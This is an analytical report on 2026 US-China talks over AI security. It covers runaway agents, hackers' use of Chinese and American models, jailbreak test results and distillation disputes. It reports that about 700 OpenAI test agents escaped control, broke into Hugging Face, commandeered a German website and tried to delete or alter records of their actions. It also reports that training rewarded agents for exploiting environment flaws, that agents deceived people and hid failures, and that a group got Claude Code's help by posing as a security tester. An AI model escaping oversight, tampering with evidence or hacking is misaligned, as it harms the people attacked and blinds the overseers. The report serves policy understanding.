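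The scale became clear on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The investigators put the number of agents at about 700, which OpenAI confirmed. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters report that the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that many tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. One in five of the agents the investigators examined had "expressed clear interest" in manipulating evidence.

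When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Open-weight models can therefore help defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without those filters.

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. On the day of Chen's report, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. They posted about 18,000 times, according to Imran Khalid's commentary *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026).

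### A joint watch for attacks

Chen's source gave no details of how joint monitoring would work, but any version would need roughly the same steps. First, someone has to notice the attack. This will often be the victim, as at Hugging Face. The model's developer may also notice if the attackers are using the model on the developer's servers, but not if they are running an open-weight model on their own machines, as some hackers reportedly do with Chinese models.

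The victim then has to tell its government, which decides what to pass on. The most useful information would probably be the addresses of the computers behind the attack, samples of the code, the model involved, and the flaw that let the intruder in. The other government could then warn its own companies, shut down machines on its territory, or ask a developer to check whether any of its agents had escaped.

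The recipient of a warning could also use the information to attack. A warning about a flaw that hasn't been repaired describes a way in, and even a list of suspicious addresses reveals something about what the sender can detect. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials have defended the talks partly by arguing that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, so they have good reason to expect the US to treat their warnings as intelligence.

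Companies within one country already exchange this kind of information. American banks have done so since 1999 through a centre that circulates its members' reports, leaving out the victim's name on request. A 2015 US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protected companies from some lawsuits over what they shared. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which would be a natural place to run the American side of an exchange with China. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, calls it a notable step towards coordinated handling of software flaws. Participation is voluntary, and the firm was still waiting to see what form the clearinghouse would take.

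Banks can share warnings because they face the same criminals and do not break into one another's networks, whereas the American and Chinese governments regularly accuse each other of doing so. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. Neither government would report an attack by its own agencies, and each might also withhold a warning about someone else's attack if the warning would expose a flaw that its own hackers were using.

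A joint watch could therefore cover only attacks that neither government ordered, such as those by criminals or runaway agents. That would still be worth having, and it would include a case like Hugging Face. But it would be hard to tell during an attack which kind it was. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in only because OpenAI told it. Even then, the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in differed materially, although both had records of the incident and were cooperating. An American and a Chinese agency would have less information and more reason to suspect that blaming a runaway agent was a cover story.

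Legal restrictions also make sharing information harder. Under Chinese rules from 2021, makers of network products must report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese company could tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but could not tell OpenAI unless Beijing made an exception. The US government uses a classified process to judge how good a model is at hacking, so its officials could not easily tell China what level of ability they consider dangerous.

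Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) nonetheless saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity, because both countries have the same weaknesses. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, made a similar point to Chen, expecting limited results but seeing a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents as an important start. This seems about right for a first stage, in which the governments might share warnings about criminals but keep more sensitive information to themselves.

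### What self-policing would ask of companies

Self-policing would leave more of the work to the developers. Each company would presumably test its models before release, monitor its own agents and warn others when something went wrong. Chen's source did not specify whom they would warn. A company could tell its own government, which would decide whether to pass the warning on. Warning companies in the other country directly would be faster, but that is hard to imagine between, say, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

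There is a reasonable case for relying on companies to police themselves. OpenAI had the records that connected its test to the break-in at Hugging Face, and probably no government agency would have made the connection sooner. Companies can also start without waiting for a law or a treaty.

But the breach is also good evidence against relying on them alone. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs but misjudged them, which can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The company also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. When the tools agents were supposed to use did not work, some agents learned to exploit flaws in their environment instead, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. A developer that has accidentally trained its agents to break rules may not be the first to notice them doing so.

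Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. After the breach, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the breach, since Hugging Face had already gone public and law enforcement was involved. But if an incident has no outside victim, or none that notices, a company can avoid such consequences by saying nothing. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to report some serious incidents to the state. The proposal Chen describes includes no penalty in either country for failing to report, and no one to check whether companies do.

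Sharing also carries commercial risks. A company that explains how someone got past its safeguards may be showing others how to do it again, and a report on an unreleased model's misbehavior can reveal how capable the model is. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both companies are American and subject to the same laws, and the public could already use the models. An exchange with Chinese competitors about models still in testing would be much harder to arrange.

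The request would also mean different things in the two countries. Chinese companies already answer to the state for much of what "policing themselves" would involve, through the internet regulator's approval process. A promise from DeepSeek would therefore in effect be partly a promise from the Chinese government, whereas one from OpenAI would not bind the US government.

### The same approach at home

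The administration was asking Chinese companies for roughly what it asked of American ones. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. He said the US was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (WRTV's *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge*). Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned him that voluntary testing of new models would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

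Trump signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks later, as PBS reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Its opening section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The order has two main parts that bear on frontier models:

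- Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- They must design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies are responsible for the framework, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Bessent therefore had a role in the American system as well as in the New York talks. The agencies had 60 days, but on 4 September Chen reported that the government had still not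 released the criteria for the reviews.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government compelled Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most powerful models. The administration was evidently willing to use the law to keep a model from foreigners, even though it left safety reviews voluntary for developers.

The disagreement over how much to restrain AI companies became much more public a week before the talks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day during a trip to Ireland (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen, and said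 "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he claimed all the US needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

Sacks told the executives that they set the pace and could slow down on their own. If they did not want superintelligence, he argued, they could agree not to build it. He has a point, but a company that slows down alone mostly gives its competitors the lead. The executives wanted a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Congress was unlikely to impose one. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted a meeting with industry leaders, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive action", but neither offered concrete steps. Garekar thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident, though the Hugging Face breach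 was arguably one already.

This left the American negotiators with little to offer. The administration relied on OpenAI's goodwill to learn about a runaway agent, so it could hardly guarantee that OpenAI would tell Beijing about one.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the US sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. This account is second-hand. The complaint was fair, though it was also convenient for Beijing because it drew attention away from the risks of Chinese open-weight models. As Khalid points out, neither the Hugging Face breach nor the takeover of the German website involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should trust American companies to police themselves when one of those companies had seen its agents misbehaving and let the test continue.

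Singer thought both governments nevertheless wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders. The notification system Bessent described publicly on 20 September suited that aim better than self-policing because it made governments responsible for warning each other. It did not settle how a government would learn what its own companies had seen.

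## Reports of hackers using DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Chen's source said the US was worried about a future Chinese model that could hack as well as Mythos. Hackers were already using weaker Chinese models. In July and August 2026 several security companies published evidence of attacks in which AI did part of the work, and most of them named DeepSeek. Within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Uren (2025) had predicted in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* that it would give Chinese cyber spies a home-grown tool.

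### State-linked hackers

The most detailed account of state-linked hacking is a Bloomberg story from late August, which NDTV also published as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Its main source, a Taiwanese company called TeamT5 that tracks hackers, said that groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malicious software. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that the researchers thought was probably DeepSeek.

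TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations. This is good evidence that the groups used AI, although the researchers said they could not always tell which model. The claim that attacks more than doubled is weaker, because the story gives no starting figure or dates and the groups may have grown for other reasons. The story also does not explain how TeamT5 connected each group to the Chinese government.

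Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". DeepSeek is also cheap to run. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, and believed it cost too much for hackers. At least for these groups, price and weak safeguards seem to have mattered more than having the best model.

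DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. On 15 September, four days before the New York talks, The Record reported that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Chen did not say that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

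### A lone operator and unidentified attackers

Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, published a very different case on 30 July. One Chinese-speaking person in the city of Zhuhai, whom the researchers describe as an opportunist, sent instructions through a messaging app to an AI agent. The agent used DeepSeek to choose targets, look up known flaws and try to exploit them. The researchers report no link to a government.

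When told to share files, the agent opened the operator's main working folder to the internet, exposing attack tools, target lists and logs. The researchers used these files and the operator's public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to work out who was behind the attacks.

The operator tried to attack more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly through the agent. All the agent's attempts that Unit 42 could reconstruct failed, because the targets required a login or lacked a setting that the attack needed. Working by hand, the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 still considers the case important because, by its estimate, a person would need hundreds of hours to find and narrow down possible targets, which the agent did in minutes. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial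 reason to stress the danger, but it is open about how little the agent achieved.

Other attackers are harder to classify. In June researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code and the attackers' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign that used DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. But the attackers also targeted financial companies and stole passwords through a payment platform, which looks more like ordinary crime.

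In August the Israeli company Dream described what it called the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked for four days in early July, broke into at least 85 Taiwanese government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but did not say who was responsible. Dream could not determine which model the agents used, so although the attack is strong evidence of what agents can do, it is not evidence about the safety of Chinese models in particular.

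Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report misuse. This also makes it hard to compare how often hackers use each country's models, since the published cases leave out misuse that developers see but do not disclose.

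### What changes when a model is open-weight

The Zhuhai operator had also tried OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI's systems refused requests that broke the company's rules. They then disabled an account that OpenAI believes belonged to the operator, before Unit 42 had shared its findings.

No developer can do this to someone running a downloaded open-weight model. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, but users can remove that training by altering the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Developers also cannot recall a release, so if they discover a way around the safeguards, they can fix the next version but not existing copies.

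The Zhuhai case is nevertheless a poor example of this problem. According to Unit 42, the operator connected directly to DeepSeek's own service rather than downloading the model, so the company could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the account, as OpenAI did. It isn't clear how TeamT5's groups accessed the model. Some of the misuse blamed on open weights may therefore come from poor monitoring, which a Chinese company could improve without changing how it releases models. The American proposal that companies police themselves would make most sense for this kind of misuse.

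Defenders use Chinese models too. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during the July break-in.

The danger added by an open release depends partly on how far the model trails the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. Defenders can use the stronger closed models during that gap to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the same safeguards, though four months is not long for a hospital or a water company to update its systems.

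### How often the models refuse

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too large to be explained by chance or small differences in method. However, the announcement was partly political, with the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", and all the models tested are now old.

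Results from the 2026 tests were more mixed. In July CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, without a stated malicious purpose. Security professionals do the same work to test their own systems, so it is hard to tell a defender from an attacker by the task alone.

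CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use on its public service, while the American models had their normal public safeguards. This comparison is a fair measure of what an attacker can get from each model, but a less fair one of how careful the companies are.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model blocked every harmful request put to it directly, including requests about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. But attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded 98–100% of the time. One successful method had been public since the previous version of the model, and testers used it unchanged.

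The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the test does not compare how often the models refuse. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and no one was defending the network.

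Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. The company said in August the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The extra work seems to have achieved little. In October the security research company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it tested, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic had said in September that fairly simple techniques could bypass the safeguards. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

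Tests of GLM-5.3 gave conflicting results about how dangerous it is. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. NIST put the model about four months behind leading American systems. But in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, nearly as often as Mythos, at 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has its own reasons to warn about open-weight models. The difference may also come from the tasks, since exploiting a single flaw is much easier than completing a long attack. If Anthropic's figure is a good guide, a model close to the one American officials feared was already available for download when they met their Chinese counterparts in New York.

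Agents at American companies had escaped their operators' control, but Reuters found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had done so. It did find at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions.

### American models and resold access

Two of the five cases that researchers described to Bloomberg involved American models. In one, staff at a startup of about ten people that sold hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, to help decrypt messages from an employee's computer. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft discovered this from thousands of screenshots that the startup had left on a public shared drive. The startup's customers included at least four hacking groups, one of whose activity overlapped with that of a group the US Justice Department says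 is backed by Beijing. Private suppliers like this make it harder to distinguish criminals from the state. In the other case, a group posed as an engineer doing a security test to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services, but a grey market of intermediaries resells access to American models. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), say in a joint advisory on distillation that these "transfer stations" help users evade geographic restrictions and make those users harder to trace. The advisory is about Chinese companies copying American models, but hackers can use similar services, and the Zhuhai operator reached Claude Code and OpenAI's tool through one intermediary.

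If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, many hackers would probably turn to resold access or keep using the models they already had. They would run a greater risk of losing their accounts. That would help, but less than opponents of open weights sometimes imply.

### Why the reports were awkward for both sides

There is no public sign that the hacking reports changed the agenda in New York. They strengthened the case for the aim Bessent had announced in May, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But the hackers in TeamT5's account worked for or with the Chinese state, so an agreement about non-state actors would not cover them, and Beijing was very unlikely to discuss them. The Zhuhai operator is a better example of a shared problem, because the agent's targets were mostly in China, which gives Chinese officials their own reason to want stronger safeguards.

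Bessent's aim is also hard to reconcile with open-weight release, because a company cannot publish a model for everyone and withhold it from criminals. Taken literally, the aim would require Chinese developers to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. Most leading American companies already keep theirs private, so they would give up very little. Free, adaptable models have won Chinese companies users around the world. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. A Chinese official could easily see a request to limit open models as an attempt to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

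The two governments might have a better chance with a narrower request, such as asking developers to test models for hacking ability before publishing the weights and to delay release if the results are bad. Z.ai did this voluntarily with GLM-5.3, although later tests suggest that its two-week delay was too short or that no amount of extra training would have been enough.

Bessent described a different remedy on 20 November, after returning from the Shenzhen summit. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead helps if defenders use the better models to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But it does not stop anyone from using DeepSeek, and the groups TeamT5 described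 were already using models well behind the American ones to break into companies.

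## Two disputes around the talks: copied models and chip controls

To protect the lead that Bessent described, the US restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and wants to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. In the months before the New York talks, American officials accused Chinese companies of training on those outputs and of getting around the chip restrictions. The most formal accusation came 11 days before the talks opened.

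### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the technique is common and often legitimate. Google, for example, makes its cheap, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. But the big American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing products, so a competitor that does this breaks its contract.

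Suppose a company wants its model to get better at analysing data. It writes tens of thousands of tasks, each telling a rival's model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. It sends them through hundreds of accounts, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the good ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a prompt of this kind as typical of those Anthropic has seen. A single request looks harmless, and only the volume and repetition of requests reveal the operation.

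The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude do this against a set of criteria, so that the scores could guide another model's training. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model more to learn from than the answer alone. None of this gives the copier the teacher's weights. Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, stresses that developers can use distillation to speed up or replace some stages of training, but not to steal a whole model.

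### What would count as evidence

An accuser has to show both that a company collected the outputs and that it used them to train a particular model. The evidence of collection is in the records of the company whose model was queried. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so no single account had to stand out. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

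Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it. This is fairly strong evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs, although Anthropic described the records in its announcement without including them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips.

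Showing that the outputs were used to train a finished model is harder. Two models may give similar answers because they learned from the same websites, which now contain a lot of AI-written text. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of identifying the "teacher" model whose outputs a "student" model was trained on, using small students they had distilled themselves. One obvious method is to pick the candidate teacher whose answers the student rates as most probable. It never picked correctly when the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B, partly because some models' answers are easy for any model to predict.

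The researchers did much better when they compared the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher's answer *y*, they calculated ℓ_R(*y*) − ℓ_S(*y*), where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), S is the student and R is the earlier version. A high score means that the answer is more probable under the student than under the earlier version, as expected if the developer trained on that teacher's outputs in between. The method picked the right teacher out of four for every student they tested.

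But each of those students had only one teacher, and the distillation was the last stage of training. Someone testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have to allow for many possible teachers and need an earlier version of the model that the same teachers had not influenced. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has its own interest in such a test.

A company can also prepare evidence in advance by watermarking its model's text, which means slightly favouring some words over others in a pattern too faint for readers to notice. Experiments in *TextSeal* (2026) showed that three kinds of watermark passed into models trained on the marked text, strongly enough for a statistical test to detect them. *Watermark Basins* (2026) identifies several things that weaken the test, including rewriting the original model's answers before training a new model on them and training the new model further afterwards.

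### The accusations, April to September

In a memo on 23 April, three weeks before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share intelligence about such campaigns with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also argued that the copied models might prove unreliable as detection improved. A State Department cable, reported by TechRadar, asked diplomats to raise the subject with other governments and mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

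The dispute resumed after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and that the administration would look into it "in the coming days or weeks", Reuters reported. He named no company and did not say what officials had found. He may have meant deliberate watermarks, which would be strong evidence if a company could show the test results, or he may have been using the word loosely for any telltale resemblance. Some resemblances are distinctive. Rawat and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models used unusual characters so often that models distilled from them did the same.

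The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms the date as 22 July. Chen later placed the accusation in June, which cannot be right because Kimi K3 did not yet exist. According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into the model. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account.

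A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

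Xian's argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic first released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it a few days later, so Moonshot had a brief earlier chance to collect outputs. Moonshot also would not have needed to train the whole model on them, because developers often add this kind of material in the last stages of training, when a few weeks could be enough. The dates make it very unlikely that most of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable, but they do not rule out some copying.

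On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable data for Kimi K3, and alleged that the company had used GPT-4o data for the earlier Kimi K2.

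The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly copied, and some details are wrong or at least careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away, so Moonshot would not have needed secret accounts to use it.

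These mistakes do not discredit the whole advisory, since Anthropic had separately described the same practice at three of the six companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which fits the accusation against Moonshot. But the mistakes are a reason to be cautious about claims the agencies did not explain. The passages alleging that the Chinese government was aware of the practice give no grounds for saying so. Awareness would also be a fairly weak charge, because a government can know what its companies are doing without ordering it.

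The agencies' broadest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work. Toner had told senators in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was probably not the main reason Chinese companies kept up. The agencies may have intelligence that Toner lacked. Still, developers train frontier models on trillions of words, so a few billion tokens would be a tiny share. Those tokens could matter more than their share suggests, because the last stages of training use far less text and strongly affect how well a model reasons and writes code. But DeepSeek, the best known of the companies, accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic found. On the public evidence, Toner's view looks more accurate.

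### China's denial

China responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the US to "stop leveling false allegations" and act on what the two presidents had agreed, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). The commerce ministry went further. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that it called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

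The commerce ministry did not clearly deny that Chinese companies had trained on American outputs. Most of its statement defended distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. The charge of double standards is partly fair, but many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. The main disagreement is whether breaking an American company's terms of service, often through resellers and false accounts, amounts to theft. Kratsios says it does, while Toner calls it a breach of contract and thinks it might also count as taking trade secrets if it lets a competitor recreate training data.

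### What chips China can use

In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, which angered China hawks in Congress, according to AIScroll's *AI Distillation Controversy*. The sales need a US licence. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but Reuters reported in February that DeepSeek had trained a model on them. It was unclear how DeepSeek got them.

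The US could also have put Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, which would make it much harder for them to buy American technology. It was still holding off on adding DeepSeek and the others that officials had flagged as security risks. In July Greer told CNBC that several agencies were considering trade action over Chinese AI, but he gave few details.

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in another country's data centres. In November 2026 the US introduced a rule restricting this. How much the rule hurts Chinese developers will depend on how strictly officials apply it.

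The two disputes are connected. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese companies make up for the chips they cannot buy, which leads people to conclude wrongly that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, which it considers another reason to restrict them. The argument has some merit, but tighter controls also make copying more attractive, since a company short of computing power has more to gain from using the answers of a competitor's model.

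### Whether the disputes harmed the talks

American officials had some reason to treat distillation as a safety issue as well as a commercial one. Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. An article in Just Security argues that the government should act mainly to keep copied abilities out of China's military and intelligence services. But weak safeguards in a Chinese model do not show that it was copied, and a company that stopped copying would not necessarily make safer models.

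Some people worry that this kind of pressure makes cooperation less likely. Lim and Kok wrote that the growing rivalry had threatened to derail the dialogue. The timing gives only limited support to this view.

| 2026 | US accusation or control | Progress of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Kratsios's memo on distillation | Trump and Xi agree to hold AI talks three weeks later |
| 21–22 July | Bessent's "watermarks" remark; Kratsios accuses Moonshot | China's foreign ministry says it is willing to work with Washington on AI |
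| 8 September | Three agencies accuse six companies | Talks open in New York on 19 September |
| November | Rule on renting chips in overseas data centres | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen the same month |

None of the accusations stopped the talks. Even the commerce ministry's angry statement of 9 September repeated that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions". Both governments wanted a successful summit, and until November the US mostly limited itself to statements. The talks went ahead partly because the US had put off the blacklisting, the step most likely to provoke the countermeasures China threatened.

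There is even less sign that the pressure gave the US leverage. Washington wanted to raise distillation at the talks, according to Chen's source, but neither government has announced any Chinese concession on it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that future meetings could discuss distillation once the two sides trusted each other more. If either side gained leverage before September, it may have been Beijing, since the US delayed the blacklisting to keep relations calm.

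The most convincing view is that the two governments can keep these disputes separate from the simplest safety cooperation. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that a system for reporting incidents needed only an acceptance that both countries were vulnerable, and did not require strategic trust first. Toner argues that the information American companies hold that matters most for safety, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, overlaps very little with the trade secrets a competitor would want. Toner was discussing disclosure to the US government and the public, but the same reasoning could apply to a limited exchange with China.

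Suspicion would still make such an exchange harder. The advisory of 8 September recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of distillation, to make the copied material less useful. The defence is understandable, although Toner warns that measures against copying can also affect legitimate customers. US security agencies had thus publicly advised American companies to give some Chinese users unreliable answers 11 days before the US asked China to discuss sharing information about AI incidents.

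## What Beijing said and wanted, July to September

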